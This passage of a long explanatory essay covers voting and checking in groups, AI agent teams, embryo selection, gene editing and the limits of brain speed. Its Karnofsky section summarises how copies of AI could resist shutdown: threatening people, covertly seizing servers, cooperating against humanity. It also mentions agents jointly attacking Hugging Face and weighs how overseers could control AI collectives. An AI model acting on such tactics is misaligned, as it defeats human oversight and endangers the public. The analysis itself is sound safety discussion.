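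Under the formula, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when voters are wrong more often than right. If each of 101 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. In the office example, every reader misses the error in report 612, so a hundred readers would vote overwhelmingly to approve the report.

Chess voters choose among more than two moves, so a good move can win with less than half the vote if the other votes are split. Krush's recommendation for the 36th move won with 37.69%, just ahead of a move the discussion board expected to lose.

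Condorcet's result also depends heavily on voters' errors being independent. Suppose that the 101 voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but that one question in five is misleading. Each voter is right 20% of the time on the misleading questions and 70% of the time on the others. The majority will get almost all of the misleading questions wrong and almost all of the others right, so it will be right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more voters would not improve that.

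Shared errors do similar damage when people average numerical estimates. If the estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n estimates are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 estimates are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

The World Team's voters were far from independent, because most of them had seen only the same four recommendations. Krush's mistake on move 54 shows how an error could spread among them. She and the board had relied partly on databases of simpler positions, which turned out to be a poor guide to the real one, and thousands of voters adopted their conclusion.

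### Many attempts and one checker

Voting needs a good share of the members to be right. A group can manage with far less if it has a checker, a procedure that reliably tells a right answer from a wrong one at much lower cost than finding the answer. One success is then enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

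1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts produce at least one right answer about 95% of the time, but this helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. About three of the 300 answers will be right, so in a vote they would lose to any wrong answer that four people gave. An answer picked at random would be right 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

The checker has to be very good. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If about three of 300 attempts are right, it will pass those and about three wrong ones, so an answer that passes has only about a 50% chance of being right.

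Attempts can also share a limitation, just as voters can share an error. A 1% success rate might mean that each attempt has a small chance of solving every problem. But it could also mean that every attempt solves the same one problem in a hundred and fails on the other 99, in which case 300 attempts are no better than one.

For most of the game against Kasparov, the World Team could check suggested moves fairly well, because other people and their computers could look for refutations. But the chess programs of 1999, the team's best means of checking, handled the queen endgame badly and began to give useless advice. The team made its losing move soon afterwards.

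### Are some groups generally abler?

In these formulas, members vote or try separately. Members of real groups also talk to each other, and some groups may do this better than others. In an influential 2010 study in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores.

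This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions, if they took fairly equal turns to speak, and if more of them were women. If this is right, good organisation can partly substitute for individual ability.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed the finding in 2017. They reanalysed data from this and later studies and found little support for a general factor. The factor explained little of the variation on many of the individual tasks. They added that a few groups that did badly at everything because they made no effort could create the appearance of a general factor. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies of 312 people in which the members' IQs accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

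In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined data from 1,356 groups and again found a general factor of collective intelligence, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. The World Team was thousands of times larger than any of these groups and could recruit grandmasters. The studies don't settle how far organisation can make up for weak members, even in groups of five.

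### Teams of AI agents

Software makes it easier to enlarge a group and control what its members do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with small teams of agents. Each agent was a language model that could work through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running code.

The researchers tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the members all talked to one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct conversation between members. The researchers tested these teams and the single agent on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave 260 combinations, because one model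 was no longer available for the last two sets. Teams and single agents had the same total allowance of steps, so each member of a team had fewer than a single agent.

| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
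| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63% by working in parallel. One agent could read the news about a company while another read its filings and a third looked at its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings.

The Minecraft tasks were mostly serial. A single agent built a certain kind of wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, arranging the materials and making the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to build the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the allowance. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the independent teams succeeded only 17% of the time.

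Teams also added less when the individual agents were better. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

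The study is good evidence about how to organise a fixed amount of work, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding more agents. The largest teams had four agents, which shared the same allowance that a single agent had to itself. A hundred agents with a full allowance each might do better, especially with a checker. For software and command-line tasks, each combination faced only 20 problems, so the small differences could easily be due to chance.

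*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines larger teams of agents that build web applications. As the team grew, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) used by each agent fell until the team had around eight agents, then rose again. Total token use kept rising. These figures measure token use, not the quality of the finished applications, so a team of eight does not necessarily do the best work.

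That paper's title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. One of his reasons was that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight workers form 28 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

### Could human-level AIs win by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone, even if each was only about as capable as a skilled person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside why they might want to and asks whether they would succeed if they cooperated against us.

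Karnofsky's argument relies on training an AI system taking far more computing power than running it, as was true of AlphaZero. He takes estimates of both amounts for a human-level system from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. The computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their population might reach billions.

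In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests several ways AIs could get around people switching off their computers, though he accepts that shutdowns would make things harder for them. They could recruit or threaten people to rent computers for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to work normally, and they could avoid open conflict until they had a secure base. He also doesn't expect rivalry between companies to protect us, because the AIs of different companies might cooperate.

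The weakest step in the argument is inferring what the population could achieve together from its size. Copies of one system would share many of its blind spots, so 100 million of them would be much less varied than 100 million people. Coordination also adds overhead, which Kim and colleagues measured even in teams of four.

But much of the work Karnofsky describes can be done in parallel and has results that are easy to check. Someone trying to break into a computer, for instance, can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so 300 attempts with a 1% chance each would be a serious threat. Large groups of agents can also cooperate in ways that nobody authorised, as about 700 did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Karnofsky's conclusion is plausible for fields where success is easy to recognise, but the headcount probably exaggerates what such a population could do in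 fields where it is hard.

### Is a collective easier to oversee?

If AI surpassed people mainly through numbers, it might be easier to control than a single, much abler mind. Readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, argued about this in response to a post called *How Smart Are Humans?*

Bostrom treats the human lead over elephants and chimpanzees as a difference in quality, but the post suggests that people might be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and owe most of their success to language, which lets them share knowledge and build on it over generations. Our advantage would then be largely collective. Acquiring language may also be a leap that can happen only once, in which case AI might become considerably more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. The author offers this as speculation and acknowledges that human children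 who grew up without language are poor evidence, because they usually also suffered severe neglect.

One commenter replied that if sharing knowledge is what matters, AI would have an even larger advantage, because a program can be copied with everything it has learned, while a student may never reach the level of an outstanding teacher. The commenter added that it might also be possible to merge two programs. The author agreed, and accepted that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth in any plausible scenario, but still thought people would have a better chance of overseeing or confining AIs whose advantage did not come from overwhelming intelligence.

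The commenter saw no important difference. If a group of AIs is collectively far smarter than any group of humans, overseeing it is hard for basically the same reasons as overseeing one very intelligent AI.

The author answered with several differences. People could prevent the AIs from communicating freely and still get useful work from each of them. They could try to give each AI acceptable goals before it met the others, and shape the group's later behaviour through its starting conditions, much as institutions shape a country. They could also stay involved in the work for longer. If progress depended on memory, data and processing power rather than on better methods of thinking, people could slow it by controlling those resources.

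Another commenter doubted that the distinction would hold at a large enough scale. This commenter thought that a genius running at 10,000 times normal speed, in 10,000 parallel copies and with instant access to the internet, would already amount to an AI god.

The author's case is strong as long as overseers control communication. The members of a collective have to exchange messages, and an overseer may be able to read, delay or block them. Kasparov had this kind of advantage over the World Team, whose plans he could read on its discussion board. But restricting messages also limits the cooperation that makes the group capable, so anyone who wants the best results has a reason to relax the restrictions. Copies of the same program might also behave alike without exchanging messages.

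Even when people control how a group communicates, they still have to judge what it produces. The fact that many ordinary minds worked on a result helps if people can check its parts separately. Otherwise, a result from a million human-level AIs may be as hard to judge as one from a single superior mind. Having more copies check it will help only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes as the copies that produced it.

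## Embryo selection and gene editing

When a problem is too hard for everyone available to work on it, another option is biological enhancement, which means raising human cognitive ability through genes, drugs, implants or other changes to living brains. The boldest claims are about genetics. Companies already rank embryos by predicted intelligence for paying parents, and some people who fear AI hope that genetic engineering will produce people more capable than anyone who has ever lived. A short formula gives the likely gain from ranking embryos. The hope of engineering unprecedented ability depends on extending the same arithmetic far beyond the people whose data produced it.

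### How a polygenic score works

People's DNA differs at millions of places. No common variant has a large effect on intelligence, but thousands of small effects add up. To estimate them, researchers collect DNA and test results from a large group of people and check, for each variant, whether people with more copies of it tend to score higher. A polygenic score for anyone else is then a weighted sum:

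S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is the estimated effect of one copy. The geneticist Sasha Gusev stresses in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that very little of this is AI. Researchers find the associations with ordinary regressions, which fit a straight line to data, and then use further regressions to shrink the weights so that the variants predict better together.

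A variant can predict test results without affecting the brain. Parents who pass on certain variants may also pass on money, books and a place in a good school, so a polygenic score can reflect these advantages as well as any genetic effect. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they usually share a home and each inherits a random mix of their parents' variants. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of color.

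A couple's embryos are siblings, so only the variance explained among siblings is relevant to choosing between them. The expected gain rises with the square root of this figure, so a company that used 15% where it should have used 5% would overstate the gain by about 73%.

Siblings also differ less than strangers do, so there is less variation to select from. As Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the genetic variance between siblings is half that of the population. Siblings' IQ scores correlate at around 0.5, so the variance in IQ within a family is also about half. The SD among siblings is therefore 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.

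### The best of ten embryos

The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with an average embryo from the same couple, is

G = E(n) × r × σ

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in SDs. r is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings, which is the square root of the share of variance the score explains, and σ is the sibling SD.

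Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, announced a set of prediction models called Vitruvian in September 2026. According to the news site Freedom Bunker, the company's white paper reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability among siblings, which implies a correlation of 0.44. The highest score among ten embryos is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above their average, and the standard deviation of IQ among siblings is about 10.6 points. The expected gain from choosing that embryo is therefore 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 IQ points, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

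The company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, advertised 14 points. The white paper's figure of 14.3 is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who skip the test get an embryo that is average on this measure, and because a bell curve is symmetrical, the average should lie about halfway between the lowest and highest scores. The white paper itself says that choosing the top embryo is worth half the gap, which is about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

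In a 2019 paper in *Cell*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.5 IQ points for five embryos and about 3 for ten. In the formula, their result corresponds to a score that explains about 4% of the variance among siblings. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how accurate the score has become, as the table shows.

| Embryos | Expected maximum (SD) | Gain if the score explains 4% | Gain at 19% | Gain at 33% |
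|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The last column is close to the limit for scores of this kind. The essayist Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates from 2016 and 2017 genetics that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores, which caps the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 9 points. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance, which would mean common variants explain about 31% of the variance in intelligence scores, close to Gwern's estimate. Even at the cap, a couple would need about a hundred embryos to gain one SD, and Freedom Bunker describes five viable embryos as typical for one cycle of in vitro fertilization (IVF).

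It is harder to say how far to trust the 19%. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, which measured ability with a short quiz in verbal and numerical reasoning. Because a short quiz is a very noisy measure, the company adjusted its result upward to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. Such adjustments are legitimate, but the adjusted figure depends on how noisy the quiz is. If lasting ability accounted for 65% of the variance in quiz results, for example, the unadjusted figure would be about 12%.

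A rival company, Herasight, claims a gain of 6 to 9 points for its own predictor. In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Herasight has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. That dispute predates Vitruvian. The two companies now claim similar gains, but both have a commercial interest in doing so, and nobody has followed selected embryos to adulthood.

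### What the advertising watchdog and the doctors decided

The gain of 7 points is an average, and individual outcomes will vary widely around it. If the 19% figure is right, the higher-scoring of two embryos will become the abler adult about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The top scorer of ten will be the ablest only about a quarter of the time, and about one in four children chosen this way will still be below the family's average.

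Karavani and colleagues found a similar pattern for height, which is easier to predict. They studied 28 large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, a company profile that reprints news stories, dates the decision to 11 September 2026, a week before the Vitruvian announcement. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), NAD reasoned that an average benefit across large groups does not show that a test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

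NAD's point is compatible with a real average gain. A casino profits reliably from a small edge because it plays many hands, even though it can't predict who will win the next one. Parents select an embryo only once or twice, so they can't count on getting the average gain.

In December 2025, the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, called polygenic screening of embryos a "nascent and unproven technology" and said that doctors should not use it in the clinic for now. MeteoWeb reports that the society would allow it only in research supervised by an ethics committee, and that it regards height, looks and IQ as outside reproductive medicine.

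Neither body can forbid the practice, and no US federal rule does. The United Kingdom bars parents from selecting embryos for certain non-medical traits. Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence later in the year, when CBS News covered the company in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence also means selecting for other things. MeteoWeb cites analyses that link selection for success at school to a higher rate of bipolar disorder. Critics in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* call the company's promise of "genetic optimization" tone-deaf marketing that disregards legitimate science. The service also only ranks existing embryos, so improving on the best one a couple produces would require building a better genome.

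### The case for people seven SDs above the average

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, works on human intelligence enhancement. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he aims to create many people whose cognitive ability is 7 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that able. Around 117 billion people have ever been born, so there has probably never been one.

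He chose this target because he thinks that making a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive today can solve in the few decades available. He would not go higher, since every further change to the process that creates humans adds risk. The post opens with a summary table of methods. He warns repeatedly that he made up the numbers in the table, but he gives reasons for the estimates in the body.

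His preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains a large number of favourable variants. The arithmetic resembles the formula for embryos. He starts from a polygenic score that explains a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, so it correlates with IQ at slightly more than 1/3. If engineers could make a genome whose score was 10 SD above the average, the person's expected IQ would be at least 10 × 1/3, or 3.3 SD, above the average, which is a gain of about 50 points.

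This would be an enormous change, but it's less than half of 7 SD. A child with average parents would have an expected IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already reaches. If the rest of the variation in IQ stayed the same, about one such child in 20,000 would reach 7 SD. To make that level the average, engineers would need a genome 21 SD above the mean on his score, or about 16 SD on a score as good as the one Nucleus claims. The 12% also comes from comparing people in general, so some of the 50 points would disappear if the figure among siblings is lower.

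Benson-Tilsen describes several ways to make the genome, including editing stem cells and assembling the best available chromosomes. Another method, iterated meiotic selection, uses meiosis, the process that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes to make eggs and sperm. If technicians could trigger meiosis in cultured cells, they could score the results, combine the best and repeat the cycle without waiting for each generation to grow up. He guesses that this could produce a genome scoring more than 10 SD above the mean in a few months, for very roughly $100,000.

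Carl Shulman and Bostrom analyzed a similar idea in 2014, optimistically assuming that the score captured every additive genetic effect. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would raise IQ by 11.5 points, and that ten successive rounds of selection would raise it by up to 130.

Selecting whole chromosomes has an advantage over editing individual variants. A variant often predicts intelligence only because it sits near another that affects it, and people usually inherit the two together. Selecting a stretch of DNA that contains both therefore captures the effect, while editing only the predictive variant does not.

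Editing even a few letters of an embryo's DNA is also still unreliable, and editing hundreds would be much harder. In June 2026, according to a Singularity Hub story that Simplify reprints, Dieter Egli and his team at Columbia University reported changing single letters in three genes in early human embryos. They found no widespread DNA damage, but many embryos were mosaics, with the edit in only some cells, and in some embryos the edited cells stopped dividing. Egli said that nobody could use the method in the clinic today.

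Even a perfect genome would not be enough, because eggs and sperm also carry chemical marks on their DNA that help control which genes are active as an embryo develops. Cells from a laboratory dish have the wrong marks, and nobody fully knows what the right ones are or how to add them. Benson-Tilsen calls correcting these epigenetic marks the main bottleneck. He suggests that some methods might avoid part of this step by using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or embryos, which already carry the correct marks.

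He is much less hopeful about editing the brains of adults. The editing molecules must reach a huge number of brain cells, would miss many of them, and can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect before adulthood, and the periods in which a child's brain learns most easily have passed. His optimistic upper limit for this method is 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 points. If achieved, that gain would be very valuable, because recipients could start work soon afterwards and could consent to the risks themselves.

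### Does the arithmetic hold beyond any known human?

A polygenic score assumes that genetic effects add up. If they do, intelligence could go well beyond that of the ablest people alive. If 10,000 coin tosses decided a person's intelligence, with each head adding the same small amount, the average person would get 5,000 heads, with an SD of 50. Someone 7 SD above the average would need 5,350. Chance almost never produces that many, but an engineer could reach that number by turning over 350 of the average person's tails, and 4,650 tails would still be left to turn.

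Breeders have pushed traits in other species well beyond their natural range. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, selection over about a hundred generations raised the oil content of maize from roughly 5% to 20%. By 2005, commercial chickens weighed more than four times as much as chickens of the same age from a 1957 breed, but fast-growing birds are prone to lameness and heart failure.

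The breeders could examine each generation before breeding the next. If most of the additive effects held but a few combinations of variants caused harm, they would have noticed and changed course. Going straight to a genome 10 or 20 standard deviations above the mean would skip the intermediate steps, and checking each step in human children would take a generation.

Families offer a partial test among people who already exist. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* predicts how the siblings of people in the top 1% of a trait should compare with the population, depending on the genetic cause. If many small effects put someone in the top 1%, their siblings should also be above average, but less so. For IQ, the top 1% average about 140, so with a sibling correlation of 0.5, their siblings should average about 120. If the cause is a new mutation with a large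 effect, the siblings should be about average. If it is a rare inherited mutation with a large effect, some siblings should be extreme and others ordinary.

In 2015, Nicholas Shakeshaft and colleagues studied about 360,000 pairs of brothers among Swedish military conscripts. They found that people in the top 5% for intelligence owed their position to the same kinds of genetic influence as everyone else. This supports the additive model, but the top 5% begins at only 1.6 SD above the mean, and no study of living people can test the model at 7 SD.

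Evolution provides a more general reason for caution. If a small genetic change could have made people cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread through natural selection already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and lists ways around it. Engineers could select far more strongly than nature did. Some changes may also have failed to spread because they used too much energy, which hardly matters to people with plenty to eat, or because they left people with fewer children, which parents and societies may not mind.

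These replies make a large gain plausible, but they don't show that it would continue smoothly to 7 SD. The score's weights also come from how ordinary people answer test questions, so an extreme genome might produce someone who is extraordinarily good at such questions but only somewhat better at inventing new ideas.

### What the ablest people achieve

In the 1920s, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs above 135. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who were tested as boys but not admitted to the study, each later won the physics prize. This is weak evidence that IQ matters little at the top, though it has become the standard example for that claim. Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 could easily win none even if its members had a hundred times the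 usual chance.

A later American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance exam, which was hard enough to distinguish among the very able. Within the top 1%, children in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. In 2013, Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 participants whose mathematical or verbal scores had placed them in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, about 44% had doctorates, compared with roughly 2% of Americans.

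These results count against the idea that extra ability stops helping above some threshold. But doctorates and patents are much smaller achievements than solving a problem no one else could solve, and the link between test scores and careers partly reflects motivation, schooling and luck. One in 10,000 corresponds to 3.7 SD above the mean, about half of what Benson-Tilsen wants, so a prediction about people at 7 SD has to assume that the trend continues nearly twice as far from the mean.

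### Would the children grow up in time?

If laboratories solved the epigenetic problem quickly and the first engineered children were born in 2032, they would turn 20 in 2052 and 25 in 2057. In Karnofsky's argument about AI winning by numbers, the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, when these children would be four. A very able child might start research early (the mathematician Terence Tao had his doctorate by 21), but that would save only a few years.

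Benson-Tilsen accepts that the method is slow, but replies that there is probably enough time, and that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out". A pause in AI development is hard to maintain, and he thinks the best use of one is to produce abler people. The children will arrive too late unless AGI is delayed by several decades, and he thinks they are needed to solve the problem before the delay runs out.

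The second half of that argument depends on how hard the problem is. If ordinary researchers could make AI safe with another 30 years of work, a delay would be worthwhile on its own, and enhancement would be a useful extra. If the problem is beyond everyone alive, giving the same people more time won't help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people must align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He also argued that they can't hand the problem to the AI, because they couldn't check a plan powerful enough to save them. Both arguments are reasons to want better human judgement rather than more speed or more workers. According to tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky sees enhancing human intelligence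 as perhaps the main way out of the danger once people have gained some time, chiefly because much cleverer people might solve the alignment problem.

### Could abler people make AI more dangerous?

Some of the enhanced people might join AI companies and help build the systems that Yudkowsky fears. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is a valid objection. He first published his reasons for thinking enhancement would lower the risk, then in January 2026 published a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2: Why it hurts*, on how enhancement could raise it.

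One of Bostrom's arguments is a version of the "reversal test", which he helped to devise. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. The first premise is open to dispute. Building advanced AI takes many very able people, so a world with fewer of them might build it later. Someone who thinks that ability is the main thing speeding AI up could therefore accept that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk.

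His argument about first attempts is stronger. People who want to build a safe AI may get only one chance, so they need to understand more in advance than people who only want a powerful one, who can try repeatedly and learn from their failures. Extra insight should therefore help the cautious side more. This assumes that the cautious can use their insight before the others succeed.

Benson-Tilsen also expects more capable researchers to see the danger of building AGI, and thinks AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were clearly smarter than them. He adds that there would be less reason to build AGI if millions of gifted people were already curing diseases. But many of today's AI developers are exceptionally capable, and they disagree widely about how dangerous their work is. Benson-Tilsen concedes that smart people can talk themselves into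 false beliefs, though he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

The timing limits both the harm and the benefit, because children who are still at school when human-level AI arrives cannot solve the alignment problem or make it worse. Editing adults' genes would bring both the harm and the benefit sooner, and the staff of wealthy AI companies would be obvious first customers.

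### Better judgement, one person at a time

Genetic enhancement would improve judgement but barely change how fast people think or how many minds can work on a problem. An engineered person would still think with ordinary neurons, so she might work through a familiar problem faster than her colleagues, but not thousands of times faster. She could still focus on only one thing at a time, and nobody could copy her.

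Benson-Tilsen also considers emulations. Unlike an engineered child's brain, an emulated brain could be sped up, copied and inspected by engineers. He prefers germline engineering partly because these capabilities could make emulation risky. A partly successful emulation might be a dangerous step towards AGI, since no skull would limit its size and gaps in the simulation could distort its values. An engineered child would start with an ordinary human brain and have an ordinary childhood.

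It isn't clear that even a person 7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would count as a quality superintelligence, because nobody knows how to convert Bostrom's benchmark, the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, into standard deviations. He concludes that biological enhancement could probably produce at least weak forms of superintelligence.

In the office example, such a person might well find the error in report 612 and explain it to the others. The gain from choosing among ten embryos would seldom be enough to produce such a person, but it would make exceptional readers more common. If every child came from the best of ten embryos and Nucleus's figures were right, about one person in 220 would have an IQ above 145, compared with one in 740 now. These readers would be no faster than the present staff, so the office would still need a hundred of them to finish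 in time.

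## Stimulants, brain implants and larger cohorts

Enhanced humans would need speed and numbers as well as ability to rival a fast emulation or a large population of AI agents. Stimulants and brain implants are the usual candidates for increasing speed. The simplest way to increase their numbers is to raise many enhanced children every year.

### What sets the brain's pace

Thinking depends on signals that travel along nerve fibres and pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. A signal moving at 10 metres a second takes a hundredth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain. At a typical synapse, the fibre then releases a chemical that drifts across a tiny gap to the next neuron. This takes up to about a thousandth of a second, and the receiving neuron usually takes several thousandths more to add up its inputs and fire.

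In nerve fibres with fatty insulation, signals travel at a speed roughly proportional to the fibre's diameter, so doubling the speed means doubling the diameter, which quadruples the volume. White matter consists mostly of such fibres, and tsvibt notes that it already fills about half of the human brain, compared with a tenth of a rodent's. If that half grew fourfold, the brain would be two and a half times its present volume and about 36% wider. With further to travel, signals would cross the brain only about 47% faster, and the synapses would be as slow as before.

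Energy and heat are harder limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and spends most of it on signalling. Thinking the same thoughts ten times as fast would take nearly 200 watts, about twice what the whole resting body uses, and the blood would have to carry away the extra heat. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure would approach 200 kilowatts. Warmth speeds up the brain's chemistry, typically two- to threefold for every 10 °C, so a brain 2 °C warmer might run 15% to 25% faster, but a fever a few degrees higher than that can cause delirium and brain damage.

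The pace of mammalian brains has hardly changed during evolution. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the largest mammalian brains have several thousand times the volume of the smallest, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. A few thick, fast fibres may make up for the longer distances in large brains. Jiang also cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles set the pace, because the proteins that make them contract are much the same in all mammals and a brain gains little by working faster than its body can move. This is speculative, but none of these limits allows the speedup of several powers of ten that speed superintelligence requires.

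### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate from measurements of behaviour that a person takes in or acts on information at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

They start with an expert typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

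2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so learning one takes 65 bits. One record-holder learned the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising ones and zeros over five minutes is equivalent to 5 bits a second.

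By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10. So slow neurons can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people pursuing only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although anyone who could weigh them all at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal, which can move in only one direction at a time. According to Scientific American, they also suspect that the need to switch between tasks and combine information from different circuits plays a part.

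The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It gives both 13 and 39 for speech, largely because the estimate depends on how well a listener can predict what comes next. But even 50 bits a second is a tiny fraction of what the eye takes in.

Critics also object to what the measure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang adds that every estimate comes from behaviour, so the brain could produce plans or ideas at a faster rate that no one has measured.

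A bit rate also doesn't reflect difficulty. A mathematician who works for a year and then correctly announces that a conjecture is true has delivered one bit. The rate shows how little information can pass between a mind and the world each second, which matters a great deal for reading reports or reacting to events, but it is a poor guide to how fast someone can work through a hard problem.

### Stimulants and hard puzzles

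Students and office workers often take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs on a task that demands systematic thought. The task, known as the knapsack problem, is to choose the most valuable combination of items that stays within a weight limit. A simple rule is to take the items with the highest value for their weight until no more fit. In the harder puzzles this rule fails, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

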